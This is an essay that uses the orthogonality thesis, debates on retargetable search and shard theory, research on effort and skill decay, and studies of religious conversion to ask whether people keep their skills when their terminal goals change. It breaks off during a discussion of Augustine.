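# Do people's skills survive a change of goals? Evidence from conversion, changes of side and career, and addiction

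## What does it mean to say that goals and skills can be separated?

Goals and skills are separable to the extent that people keep their skills when their goals change. For example, a surgeon may become religious in middle age, or a weapons chemist may defect to the country his weapons were meant to be used against. Theorists in the philosophy of mind and the study of intelligent agents disagree about how much of their ability such people should keep.

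Most of the debate is between two positions. On the swappable-goal model, a mind contains a general problem-solver that works for any goal, so a person can exchange one goal for another and keep their skills. On the co-shaped model, values and skills shape each other over years of learning, so changing one changes the other. The cleanest experiment would be to alter one ultimate desire in an adult brain and measure what else changed. Nobody can do that deliberately, though it has happened by accident in a few medical cases. The evidence therefore comes from people whose goals changed during their lives: religious converts, recruits to violent movements, scientists who changed sides, former extremists, career changers and people with addictions.

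### Aims and skills

A terminal aim is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental aim is something they want only because it serves another aim. In Arbital's online reference entry *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, the instrumental example is opening a car door, which people do because they want to drive somewhere. The terminal example is chocolate, which someone who enjoys it can want without considering any further consequence.

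In life, means and ends are harder to tell apart. An essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects writing on rationality, attributes this to the mind's rather ad hoc way of keeping track of its goals and says that "Humans are experts at planning, not experts on planning". A man who has worked for money for thirty years may not know whether he still wants it for what it buys or for its own sake.

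The philosopher David Hume offered something close to a test in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He observed that he wills some actions only because he believes they will bring about a good he desires. Once he discovers that the belief is false, those actions "must become indifferent to me". So one can convince a man that his errand will not get him what he is after, and then see whether he still wants to run it. If he does, either the errand was never purely a means to that end or something in him has not adjusted to his new belief.

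Skill here means what a person can do when they try, as distinct from what they choose to do. A change of goal alters their choices at once. A reformed pickpocket no longer steals, though his fingers may be as quick as ever. Only a real attempt would show how much skill he has left. Carry-over is the share of earlier skill that a person can still use after a change of goal or task.

### From Hume to a general-purpose search

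Hume rejected the old idea that reason and passion compete for control of the will. He argued that reasoning discovers how things connect but doesn't by itself move anyone to act. His example is a merchant who adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. The arithmetic gives him the sum but doesn't make him want to pay it. This is why Hume called reason "the slave of the passions" and made the deliberately outrageous claim that a man could prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger without any error of reasoning. The swappable-goal model grew out of this separation of reasoning from motive, which implies that an embezzler could use the same arithmetic as the merchant.

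Nearly three centuries later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more precisely and named it the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a paper about what artificial minds might want, proposes that knowing how intelligent a mind is tells us almost nothing about its final goals, because a brilliant mind and a dull one could each, in principle, want nearly anything. By "final goals" Bostrom meant what this section calls terminal aims, and by "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a hedonist who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The preference is bizarre and perhaps irrational, but the man could still plan impeccably to satisfy it.

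Bostrom qualified the thesis. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and a clever mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay clever for long. He also noted that the thesis is about what is logically possible and does not imply that anyone could easily give a mind the goal they intended.

A further limit, which matters more for human cases, is that the orthogonality thesis concerns only which combinations of goals and skills could exist. It would be true if a brilliant saint and a brilliant swindler were both possible people, even if nobody could change from one into the other without losing that brilliance. The thesis therefore leaves room for the swappable-goal model but does not establish it, because that model depends on a claim about how a single mind works.

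John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made such a claim in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He suggested that if an AI system contained a distinct planning process, engineers with good enough tools could locate it and point it at a goal of their choosing. Many readers were confused about what he meant by a planning process, so he wrote a second post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), and took most of its examples from people. He defined a general-purpose search as a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. It need not solve every problem. Because the goal is an input, one can swap it and run the same process again, which makes the search retargetable.

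Route-finding is a simple example. A program that finds a route from Los Angeles to Seattle will also find one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and it does so while planning the longer trip, because that trip breaks into shorter ones. Wentworth emphasized this. Planning constantly creates smaller problems, so a planner that can take any of them as its next goal is more useful than one built for a single destination.

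### The maze and the chess engine

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued in the comments under Wentworth's first post that no planner can examine every possible plan. A system limited to 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then most of the intelligence lies in whatever produced the shortlist. If years of learning have tuned that part to the old goal, a system given a new goal will only pick the best plan from a list made for the old one.

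The shortcuts that produce the shortlist are heuristics, which speed up the search for a good plan. A heuristic may work for many goals or only one. Wentworth and Shah disagreed mostly about which kind is more common, and the thread contains one clear example of each.

Wentworth's example was a maze. A standard method called A* (pronounced "A star") explores a maze by scoring each square *n* it might visit next:

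*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

Here *g*(*n*) is the distance already walked to reach the square and *h*(*n*) is a guess at the distance still to go. The program explores the squares with the lowest scores first. A good guess is the straight-line distance to the exit, which would be the shortest path if there were no walls. For a square at (2, 3) and an exit at (8, 11), the guess is √(6² + 8²) = 10. If the exit moves to (2, 15), the guess becomes 12. The programmer has changed only the exit's two coordinates, so the formula stays the same and the stored positions of the walls are still correct.

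Wentworth called ignoring some constraints "problem relaxation", and he thought people do it all the time. Someone with a full calendar who is planning a trip to the grocery store first looks for a free hour, ignoring everything else. They then consider the other constraints, such as the need to take frozen food straight home. A busy person can use the same first step to plan a meeting, a workout or a holiday. Wentworth concluded that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the objective, because the limits on time, money and movement stay the same when the goal changes. He did not claim that any one heuristic works everywhere, since straight-line distance, for example, doesn't help someone moderate an online debate.

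Another commenter gave Stockfish, a leading chess engine, as an opposing example. Stockfish looks ahead through possible moves, a method that would work for any goal. Its strength comes from highly specialised judgements about whether a position is likely to lead to a win. Suppose its owner now wants it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. Taken literally, this is trivial, because each side starts with eight pawns and can never gain one, so the sensible reading is to keep as many as possible until the game ends. The old judgements would now mislead the engine. For example, turning a pawn into a queen is usually the best thing that can happen to a pawn, but under the new goal it means one pawn fewer. The engine may also consult an endgame table, which stores the result of perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left. Those results concern winning and drawing, so someone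 would have to compute the whole table again.

With the pawn goal, Stockfish would keep the rules of the game and its procedure for looking ahead. Some of its judgement would probably survive by accident, because a side with more pieces can also guard more pawns. The method for building an endgame table would survive too, although running it again would take a lot of computation. The commenter concluded that good heuristics for the pawn goal would need "an entirely parallel learning process", and that the engine would be far weaker without them, because heuristics multiply the speed of a search rather than just adding to it. He compared random sorting with quicksort, an efficient sorting method. Putting ten cards in order by shuffling them until they happen to come out right takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort needs about 25 comparisons. The comparison illustrates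 the value of structure well, but it is an odd one for his side of the argument, because quicksort is specialised for sorting but can serve any goal within that task, since it will sort by any rule it is given.

The commenter applied the point to people. Humans are general problem-solvers, he wrote, but they are still far better at climbing mountains than at playing Go, and far better at seeking status than at building large iron cubes. Another participant replied that nobody had claimed a general problem-solver must be equally good at everything. That seems right, and the question for humans is then how much of their skill is general and how much is tied to particular goals. A person's knowledge of a city resembles the maze heuristic, while a salesman's feel for when a customer is about to give in may be closer to an endgame table.

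### Values and skills that grow together

The chess engine's goal is still separate from its machinery, even if the machinery fits only that goal. On the co-shaped model, a person may not have two separate parts to begin with. The best-known statement of this model in the debate is the shard theory of human values, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, describes their central idea that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making" and that these influences, or "shards", form through events that the brain registers as rewarding.

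The summary's example is friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates, and a process called credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. After many such events, the person tends to think in those ways whenever friends are around. Pope and Turner would call this tendency a friendship shard, and on their account, valuing friendship means having such a tendency.

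*Shard theory is it true for humans*, a later post, repeats another of Pope and Turner's examples, a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns that it helps to grab at the pouch, then to move around to find it, and then to keep track of where it might be. In this account, the baby's desire for juice and its skill at getting juice develop together. Pope and Turner describe human values as sets of "contextually activated heuristics", whereas Wentworth used "heuristics" for the planner's shortcuts, which are part of its skill. When several shards are active at once, Pope and Turner picture them as bidding, each for the plans that would have led to its reward in the past.

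They were writing about how values form, so a prediction about skill takes one more step. Suppose a trial lawyer who has spent twenty years wanting to win now sincerely wants only to reconcile people, and she is asked to do her best at cross-examining a witness in a mock trial. On the swappable-goal model, she should be as good as she was before the change. On the co-shaped model, part of her skill was a habit of attention that wanting to win had built and kept active, so that she noticed a witness's hesitation because it was an opening. Without that desire she may notice less, however hard she tries. The co-shaped model also predicts that, if reward has built the means into a shard of its own, she may go on feeling the pull of such openings for years after she has stopped wanting to win. Hume, by contrast, thought that a means loses its appeal as soon as a person sees that it no longer serves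 the end.

In shard theory, different shards can share the same knowledge. Shards influence which plans a person chooses by drawing on a model of the world, and the juice shard and the friendship shard can use the same one. The lawyer would therefore still know the law of evidence after a change of goals. On a reasonable reading of the co-shaped model, factual knowledge carries over well, and the losses are mostly in what a person notices and which ideas come to mind unprompted.

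Some critics of the theory object that twin studies trace part of the variation in human biases to genes, which fits poorly with an account based mainly on rewarded experience. Its defenders answer that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution is unlikely to have encoded mathematics in the genome, and that genes may instead affect how parts of the brain learn. This dispute is less important here because, even if genes fixed many terminal aims, the skills that people learned while pursuing those aims could still be tied to them.

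### Drift through practice and neglect

A more modest view is that skills carry over intact at first and then gradually change to suit the new goal, because the person practises what that goal requires and neglects the rest. This view doesn't depend on any claim about the architecture of the mind.

Bostrom contributed part of this drift view by noting that the usefulness of a cognitive ability depends on an agent's final goals and its situation. If an ability takes time and effort to acquire or maintain, an agent may be better off with less of it. His example was the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. The animal's situation changes but, as far as anyone can tell, its goals do not, so the example illustrates the loss of an ability that is no longer useful, but not a change of goals.

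The drift view and the swappable-goal model make the same prediction about the lawyer's first week as a mediator. After ten years, the drift view predicts that she will respond more slowly in court and recognize more quickly the terms on which two angry people might settle. An observer could then easily mistake her for a case of the co-shaped model. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing her skills soon after the change and by comparing her with a lawyer who left the courtroom for ten years but never stopped wanting to win. If lack of practice is the whole cause, the second lawyer's courtroom skills should have declined just as much.

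### Could an adult's search take a new target?

In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah asked Wentworth whether someone who could read every mechanism in an adult's brain and edit it at will could easily retarget that person's search toward a different goal. Shah expected "no". Wentworth expected "basically 'yes'", although he thought the result would be quite different from a human.

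Wentworth's evidence was the job of one employee, Benito, whose duties included setting moderation policies for the web forum LessWrong. Over a couple of years, Benito had also built a prototype office, dealt with neighbours who complained about a party, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and chosen which of hundreds of job applicants to try out. He had done most of these things only once, and Wentworth, judging as one of the users, thought he had done them decently. Wentworth inferred that a person clearly has a retargetable search process, and that other people retarget it all the time.

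Wentworth then conceded that most people seem to spend little of their time on such a search and "mostly just operate out of cache", meaning they reuse answers they already have. When pressed to say what they would point the search at, they are unsure. He expected a person with one target hardwired into the search to be very unlike an ordinary human, because that person would pursue that target single-mindedly. If everyday competence is largely a store of old answers, then what survives a change of aim depends on whether those answers suit the new one. Wentworth had grounds for optimism, since many small problems, such as how to get money or win someone's cooperation, come up under almost any aim, but Shah's worry about the shortlist applies to the rest of the stored answers.

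Shah also asked which part of the person the editor would change. He said that something in a human already decides, moment by moment, what to point the search at, and asked whether the plan was to cut that part out. Wentworth answered that a search calls on itself to solve smaller problems, and should go on doing so. The editor would change only the "outermost call", the goal that all the smaller ones serve. Shah accepted that a mind could have this structure. But he still expected minds to be closely tuned to the domains they had learned in, with search in a minor role, so he expected trouble with a human. Neither man offered data on people beyond Benito's list.

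The list is flawed as evidence because every item on it is an inner call rather than the "outermost call". Benito presumably found the housing and shipped the books for the same underlying reasons, whether those were his salary, a cause he believed in or loyalty to his colleagues. In Hume's terms, his willing of each task was "only secondary". The list supports the claim that people can plan for a wide range of instrumental aims, but it contains no case in which a terminal aim changed.

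The gap matters in practice because a person who takes on a task keeps their old terminal aims. Those aims motivate the effort, set the standard for good enough work and rule out some methods. If the only way to house 13 people had been to defraud a landlord, Benito could have refused the task. When a terminal aim changes, the person's motivation and limits may change too. A defender of the swappable-goal model can reply that planning is the same activity whether the goal is borrowed or one's own. The defender may be right, but is assuming that the old aims contributed nothing to the skill, which is false under the co-shaped model.

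Bostrom gave an everyday example of a terminal aim that does change. Someone who decides to have a child may not yet value that child, or even like children much, but may correctly predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake. On a given evening, that parent and a paid babysitter do almost the same things for different reasons. The babysitter could take a job in a shop next week without changing what she ultimately wants. Aims and tasks can therefore change independently. An aim-by-task table sorts cases by whether each of them changed, so that flexibility like Benito's isn't mistaken for evidence about conversion.

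## What would count as a fair test in human lives?

Most people who change their goals also change their daily tasks, so either change could cause a drop in their performance. The aim-by-task table separates the two changes.

| | Old task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Old aim | An accountant who carries on as before | A researcher who changes field out of the same curiosity |
| New aim | A convert who stays in the same job | A chemist who joins a violent sect and makes weapons for it |

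The convert is the most useful case in the table because unfamiliar duties can't explain an early change in the quality of her work. The researcher shows how much an unfamiliar task affects the work of someone whose goal hasn't changed. The accountant shows how time affects everyone's work, through age, forgetting and new software. The chemist attracts by far the most attention but is the hardest of the four to interpret, because everything in his life changed at once.

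### Has the aim really changed?

A person belongs in the bottom row only if a terminal aim changed, and their own word is weak evidence that it did. A man who joins a strict religious community after a divorce may now want to serve God for its own sake, or he may only want company, as he always did, and have found it there. In the second case, religion is a new means to an old aim, so he belongs in the top row however devout he looks.

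An observer can adapt Hume's errand test to this man by watching what he does when practising his religion no longer brings him company, or when he can find company elsewhere. His aim is probably new if he stays in the community after his friends leave, or keeps fasting when nobody would know. It probably isn't if an old friend offers him a room in a lively house and he stops going to services within a month.

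Persistence can mislead, though, because a man who has attended weekly services for ten years may still attend out of habit. His choices in new situations are better evidence, such as whether he accepts an inheritance on conditions that his faith forbids.

Beliefs can also change while the terminal aim stays the same. A banker who has always wanted above all to obey God may leave the bank the day after a new preacher persuades her that God forbids lending at interest. Her terminal aim is still to obey God. An observer who mistakenly puts her in the bottom row, and then finds that she is still good with figures, will count her as someone who changed her aim and kept her skills. Such mistakes bias the evidence towards the swappable-goal model.

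### What goes into a performance

Other people can't observe skill directly. They see performance, which also depends on how hard someone tries and what they have to work with. A rough formula is:

*P* = *K* + *H* + *E* + *R*

*P* is a score out of 100, and each letter on the right is the number of points one ingredient adds. *K* is general knowledge, including facts, methods and any shortcuts that serve many goals. *H* is the person's goal-specific heuristics. *E* is effort, and *R* is resources such as equipment, money and colleagues. Skill, or competence, is *K* + *H*.

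Adding the terms is a simplification. Someone who makes no effort will achieve nothing, whatever they know, which suggests that effort should multiply the other terms. Psychologists long believed that ability and motivation do multiply, but Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018) concluded that they add. *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability* pooled data on roughly 8,500 to 11,300 people, depending on the analysis. Additive effects made up about 91% of the variance in job performance that ability and motivation together explained. Another group of psychologists challenged the analysis in 2021, and Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*. The 2018 samples probably included few people who had all but stopped trying, and over a narrow range of effort a product behaves much like a sum. The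 additive formula is therefore reasonable for someone who still does the job but poor for someone who has given up.

There is also some reason to treat ability and motivation separately. *The relative importance of intelligence and motivation as predictors of school achievement* (Kriegbaum, Becker and Spinath, 2018) combined 74 studies. School achievement correlated at 0.44 with intelligence and 0.27 with motivation, while intelligence and motivation correlated at only 0.17 with each other.

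The models differ over which term changes, and when. For a convert who keeps the same job, equipment and daily practice, the swappable-goal model predicts that *K* and *H* will be unchanged in the first month, and that after ten years they will have lost only what age and forgetting would have taken anyway. *E* may fall at once because she cares less about the firm, or rise at once because she now believes that God wants honest work from her.

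On the co-shaped model, *H* falls immediately and *K* holds. Ten years later, *H* may have recovered, because she has had time to develop heuristics that suit her new aim. On the drift view, nothing falls in the first month, and little will change in ten years either if the job makes the same demands every day.

After ten years all three models could therefore put her at the same score, and biographers seldom have an earlier measurement.

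### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A chemist scores 80 at a pesticide company, joins a violent sect, and scores 60 on his work there. The scores of three other chemists, who did not change their aims, suggest that the new aim did not reduce his skill by a quarter, even though his apparent carry-over was 60/80, or 75%.

| Source of the loss | Who supplies the estimate | Their score | Points lost |
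|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the task | A chemist who moves to equally unfamiliar work in a good laboratory | 72 | 8 |
| Poorer equipment | A chemist who does her old work in a laboratory as bare as the sect's | 75 | 5 |
| Lower effort | A chemist who does his old work but tries only as hard as the recruit | 77 | 3 |
| New aim | Nobody (this is the remainder) | – | 4 |

All three began at 80. The first comes from the old-aim, new-task cell of the table, and the other two from the old-aim, old-task cell. Subtracting their losses from the recruit's leaves 20 − 8 − 5 − 3 = 4 points, so with a familiar task, good equipment and full effort he would have scored 76, a carry-over of 95%. In the formula, the loss from poor equipment reduces *R*, and the loss from low effort reduces *E*. The loss from the unfamiliar task reduces *K* and *H* together, because some of what he knew no longer applies.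 If the co-shaped model is right, the remaining 4-point loss reduces *H*.

The remaining cell provides a check. A chemist who converts but stays at the pesticide company, with the same equipment and effort as before, should score about 76. If she scores 80, something else in the recruit's life, such as secrecy or lack of sleep, probably lowered his score by those four points.

The remainder also includes any errors in the three estimates subtracted to reach it. If each estimate could be wrong by 2 points in either direction, the loss from the new aim could be anywhere from −2 to 10 points. Multiplying the three proportional losses instead of adding them matters less here. It gives a predicted score of about 65, leaving 5 points for the new aim instead of 4. Real cases rarely have scores, so a historian can usually say only which of the comparison chemists is missing.

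### Low effort can look like low ability

A saleswoman who has stopped caring about commission will sell less, and her manager may conclude that she has lost her skill. One way to check is to give her a strong reason to do well and test her again. For years the best-known evidence on how much such incentives could matter was *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*, by Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues (2011). They pooled experiments that rewarded people for good scores on intelligence tests, and found an average gain of 0.64 standard deviations, a little under 10 IQ points.

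That estimate has not held up. One of the pooled experiments was a 1978 study by Stephen Breuning, a child psychologist who claimed that rewards such as record albums and portable radios raised IQ scores. In 1987 the US National Institute of Mental Health found that he had fabricated results in later work. The journal retracted the 1978 study in December 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *More than three decades after misconduct ruling* (2025).

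When Duckworth and her co-authors recalculated without Breuning's data, the effect shrank but was still statistically significant. However, all four of their checks now pointed to publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, up from one in 2011. After they corrected for that bias, the effect was no longer significant. *Is Trying Harder Enough?* (Bates, 2025) quotes the corrected estimate as 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points. Duckworth's team retracted the whole article in May 2025, although its second part, a long-term study, needed no correction (Retraction Watch, *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report*, 2025).

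Newer experiments with adults point to a small effect or none. Gignac (2018) observed that only two of the 46 samples in the 2011 analysis consisted of adults. In *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort*, he gave 99 adults a set of intelligence tests with and without payment for doing well. Payment raised the effort they reported but not their scores. Bates gave 500 adults a paper-folding test twice and offered a randomly chosen half £2 for beating their first score. The offer raised the effort they said they would make, but he estimated that extra effort had close to zero effect on scores. In a larger study of 1,237 people, the standardised estimate was 0.27, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.62. Bates concluded that effort doesn't raise scores, but that interval is too wide to support such a strong conclusion.

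People who weren't already trying hard may respond differently to payment. In *Measuring Success in Education* (2019), Gneezy, List and colleagues offered payment to students in two American and four Shanghai high schools. The Americans improved substantially, but the Shanghai students, who are among the world's top scorers, did not. The Shanghai students were plausibly already doing their best, and paid volunteers in an online experiment may be too. Each of Bates's paper-folding tests also lasted only three minutes, while a convert can put effort into months of preparation and practice.

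Lack of effort is unlikely to explain a large drop in a convert's performance if she still wants to do the job well, but it could explain much of the drop if she has stopped caring. It is fairest to judge her skill when her new goal gives her every reason to succeed. If the saleswoman now raises money for her church, her best month of fundraising is better evidence of her skill than her worst month at the firm.

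### Skills fade without use

People who change their lives often stop practising what they used to do. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles in which people learned a task, stopped practising it and were later tested again. After more than a year, the average loss was 1.4 standard deviations according to the paper's text, or about 1.3 according to its table of results. A loss of 1.4 would put the average person below about 92% of people fresh from training. The paper instead describes this as people performing at under 92% of their earlier level, which doesn't follow from the number. Only three results covered gaps of more than a year, and 88% of all the results came from laboratories.

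Skill declined by 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and by 0.75 on physical ones. Surroundings may matter as well. People who took the second test under the same conditions as the first lost 0.94, while those who took it under different conditions lost 2.07, though the second figure comes from only four results. Tests could therefore underestimate the skill of people who change goals and surroundings at the same time. A chemist, for example, could seem to have lost skill that he would show again in his old lab.

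A newer review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 effect sizes for skills that involve movement. Without practice, people had lost half their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months and half their gain in speed after about 13. The average loss in accuracy grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month. At that rate the loss would reach 9.6 standard deviations in ten years, which is implausibly large, so the decline must level off at some point.

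These rates probably overstate how much skill professionals lose. Continuing to practice a skill after first mastering it helps preserve it, and a lawyer with twenty years in court has done far more of this than a volunteer who learned a task last week. Earlier reviewers thought such practice was the most important protection against skill loss. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but few of the studies they reviewed had measured it.

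The reviews also disagree about which skills fade fastest. In the 1998 data, fixed sequences such as preflight checks held up better than open-ended tasks, but *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* found the reverse. A historian therefore has no standard rate of decay to subtract from a convert's losses, and so needs a comparison like the one between the two lawyers.

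### Who changes, and who tells the story

People usually choose these changes themselves. A scientist whose work is going badly has more reason to change course than one who has just won a prize, so poor work after a conversion may only continue an earlier decline. Recruiters can bias the evidence in the opposite direction by picking the most able candidates. Performance records from several years before the change help with both problems. Changes that neither the person nor a recruiter chose are better evidence still. For example, a laboratory's closure can force a change of task, and a brain injury can change a person's aims, though the injury is a fair test only if it did not impair the person's other abilities.

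A fair test must also include the people nobody writes about. Suppose that 1,000 accountants convert, and that 20 of them can no longer cope, 5 do something extraordinary and 975 carry on working as before. If journalists and biographers cover only the first two groups, their readers will think that conversion leaves 80% of accountants unable to cope, when the true share is 2%.

Converts also retell their own lives, and may describe their old selves as more lost, or more gifted, than they were. One of Bates's experiments suggests that an outcome can quickly change how people describe what they did. He asked 393 adults how hard they would try on a 90-second reasoning test, and afterwards how hard they had tried. The correlation with their scores was 0.03 for the first answers and 0.24 for the second. Bates thinks people judged their effort partly by how well the test had gone, though they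 may simply have known more about their effort once they had made it. If Bates is right, the distortion took only minutes, and a convert describing events from twenty years ago has had much longer to rework them, often among people who prefer one version. Exam results, laboratory notebooks and personnel files from before the change are less prone to this distortion, because the people who wrote them did not know that a conversion was coming.

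## What changes in a person at religious conversion, and what stays?

Psychologists have studied religious conversion for more than a century, often looking for its effects on personality. Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) reviewed this research in *Religious Conversion and Personality Change* and concluded that conversion affects some levels of personality more than others. It seemed to have little effect on the Big Five, the broad traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. But it could transform a person's goals, attitudes, behaviour, identity and sense of what life is for. This seemed to hold for both sudden and gradual conversions, and for both old and new religions.

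Converts' aims change while much of the rest of the person stays the same, which fits the swappable-goal model, but this evidence concerns traits rather than skills. A trait is how someone tends to behave. A shy, disorganised violinist may play superbly, and nothing in the review implies that she would play better or worse if she became outgoing and tidy. Paloutzian and colleagues also warned that most of the research was retrospective, so many converts were describing their former selves from memory.

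Later researchers have followed large groups of people for years, during which some converted. They did not measure ability either, but their studies give some idea of whether converts' aims really changed, and whether their mood or diligence changed too. Changes in mood or diligence could affect a convert's work without any change in skill.

### Traits before and after

Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues used nine years of data from a panel of 31,604 New Zealanders. According to a summary on the religion website Patheos, converts' personalities did not shift before conversion, but afterwards they scored higher on conscientiousness, honesty-humility (modesty and a lack of greed) and neuroticism (low emotional stability).

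*Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024) used eleven waves of a survey of about 20,000 Dutch adults, of whom 181 became Christians and 450 left Christianity. *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues) surveyed Chinese participants in Hong Kong and Macau over three years, during which 46 of 455 non-Christians became Protestants. It compared these converts, whose average age was about 24, with 92 people who were Christians throughout and 92 who never were, matching the groups for gender, age, education and household income.

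| Study | Converts | Change in converts' traits |
|---|---|---|
| Stronge and colleagues, New Zealand | From a panel of 31,604 | Higher conscientiousness, honesty-humility and neuroticism |
| Bleidorn and colleagues, Netherlands | 181 | Slightly lower emotional stability, extraversion and agreeableness |
| Hui and colleagues, Hong Kong and Macau | 46 | No change that set them apart from the other two groups |

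None of this looks like a new temperament. The Hong Kong result doesn't contradict the Dutch one, because a study with only 46 converts could easily miss small changes. Both results differ from those of an earlier study that Hui and colleagues describe, in which converts and their close acquaintances recalled what the converts had been like before. By these recollections, the converts had become more stable, outgoing, agreeable and conscientious, whereas the Dutch panel found small declines in the first three traits.

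The studies conflict over whether conversion calms people. Converts became more neurotic in New Zealand and slightly less stable in the Netherlands, but in Hong Kong their anxiety and stress fell more sharply than other people's. Patheos suggests that joining a religion in a largely secular country may be isolating, but that doesn't easily explain the Hong Kong result, because Hui and colleagues describe Hong Kong as highly secular too. The questionnaires may partly explain the conflict. The Hong Kong team measured symptoms of anxiety and stress separately from the trait of emotional stability, and only the symptoms changed differently in converts than in other people.

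The changes in people who leave a religion are not simply the reverse of those in people who join one. In the Dutch panel, agreeableness fell slightly at the time of the change both in people who joined Christianity and in people who left it. A plausible reason is that any change of religion strains relations with family and friends. The New Zealand deconverts had already become less agreeable before they left. Hui's team followed Chinese Protestants for three years and found no single pattern of change among those who lost or changed their faith, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

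Traits may also help cause the change of aim. In *Religiosity Change and its Effects on Personality*, Lenhausen analysed eleven years of data on more than 12,000 Dutch people and compared each person with their own usual level. When people became more agreeable or more extraverted than usual, they tended to believe more strongly in God later on. For agreeableness, the reverse was also true. A before-and-after comparison that starts on the day of baptism would miss any trait changes that came before it.

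### How much do converts' aims change?

The 1999 review also concluded that goals and values change a great deal, which is harder to confirm. Hui and colleagues asked people to rate ten values as guiding principles in their lives. Over the three years, converts came to care more about tradition and benevolence (the welfare of people close to them). Their concern for achievement fell faster than other people's.

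The researchers reported the size of each effect as a partial eta squared:

partial η² = variation explained by the effect ÷ (variation explained by the effect + unexplained variation)

The effect size here measures how differently the converts, the Christians and the non-Christians changed over time. It was 0.057 for tradition, 0.040 for achievement and 0.038 for benevolence. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. Four-fifths of the people in this comparison never converted, so the converts' own change needs a separate measure. Their benevolence rose by an average of 0.43 standard deviations of the individual changes, calculated from the reported test statistic of 2.92 for 46 people (2.92 ÷ √46).

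The tradition result is the largest of the three but also the least secure. A scale's reliability measures how closely the answers to its questions agree, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The tradition scale's reliability was 0.35, compared with 0.83 for benevolence and 0.70 for achievement. The paper's discussion also lists power among the values that converts gave up, but in its results converts hardly changed on power, while non-believers came to care more about it.

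So converts did change what they told researchers they cared about, but the changes were much smaller than the "profound, life transforming changes" described in the review. The average may hide a few dramatic conversions. The questionnaire may also have missed the main change, because it asked about general values. A woman who used to help her neighbours out of kindness and now does it to serve God could give benevolence the same rating both times, although her terminal aim is new.

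Interviews are better at detecting that sort of change, and they suggest it is often less abrupt than the word "conversion" implies. For *Religious conversion and self transformation*, Stout and Dein (2013) interviewed eleven born-again Christians connected with one Church of England congregation in London. They said they now lived for God rather than for themselves, which sounds very much like a new terminal aim. Yet for most of them, conversion had strengthened Christian beliefs they already vaguely held. One man in his forties said his faith had always been there, but dormant. The Dutch converts attended services and prayed more as conversion approached, but their belief in God did not increase. Some of them may have joined a church for the sake of a spouse or a community, in which case they belong in the top row of the aim-by-task table.

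People who stop believing may keep some of their old values too. Saroglou, Karim and Day (2020), in *Personality and values of deconverts*, surveyed 404 Belgian adults and found that former believers held conservative values about as weakly as people with a secular upbringing, but fell midway between that group and believers in spirituality and benevolence. The researchers surveyed them only once, so the difference between former believers and people with a secular upbringing could be left over from a religious upbringing or have been there all along.

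These findings make conversion a weaker test of the swappable-goal model. If many converts have only strengthened an aim they already had, they should keep their skills under any of the models. The drop in concern for achievement also means that a convert's work may get worse through lower effort alone.

### Egypt's gold

The panel studies did not test ability, so the better evidence on what converts do with their abilities comes from people whose work survives. Some of the best documented are the educated Romans who became Christians in the fourth century. They had been trained above all in rhetoric, the art of persuasive speech, with pagan authors as models. Many of them had to decide whether a Christian could go on using that training.

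Augustine, in *On Christian Doctrine* (*De doctrina christiana*), argued that Christians could keep what was useful in pagan learning. He compared it to the gold and silver that the Israelites took from the Egyptians when they left slavery in the biblical story of the Exodus. The Israelites rightly abandoned the Egyptians' idols, but the gold was good even though idolaters had owned it. Pagan schools taught superstition alongside useful knowledge and sound moral rules, and Augustine thought Christians should take the useful part and use it to preach the gospel. He also thought that pagan superstitions about music were no reason for a Christian to give it up, and that a Christian could study harps without taking an interest in the theatre.

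This is close to the swappable-goal model, in which a person can put the same skill to a new purpose. In the fourth book of the same work, Augustine said that rhetoric can serve truth or falsehood equally well, and asked why the defenders of truth should go without it. He pointed to earlier converts as evidence. Cyprian, Lactantius and Victorinus had all taught rhetoric before they wrote for the Church, and Augustine described Cyprian as leaving Egypt loaded with gold, silver and fine clothes. His list is persuasive but selective, because a rhetorician who could no longer write after converting would have left no books for Augustine to admire.

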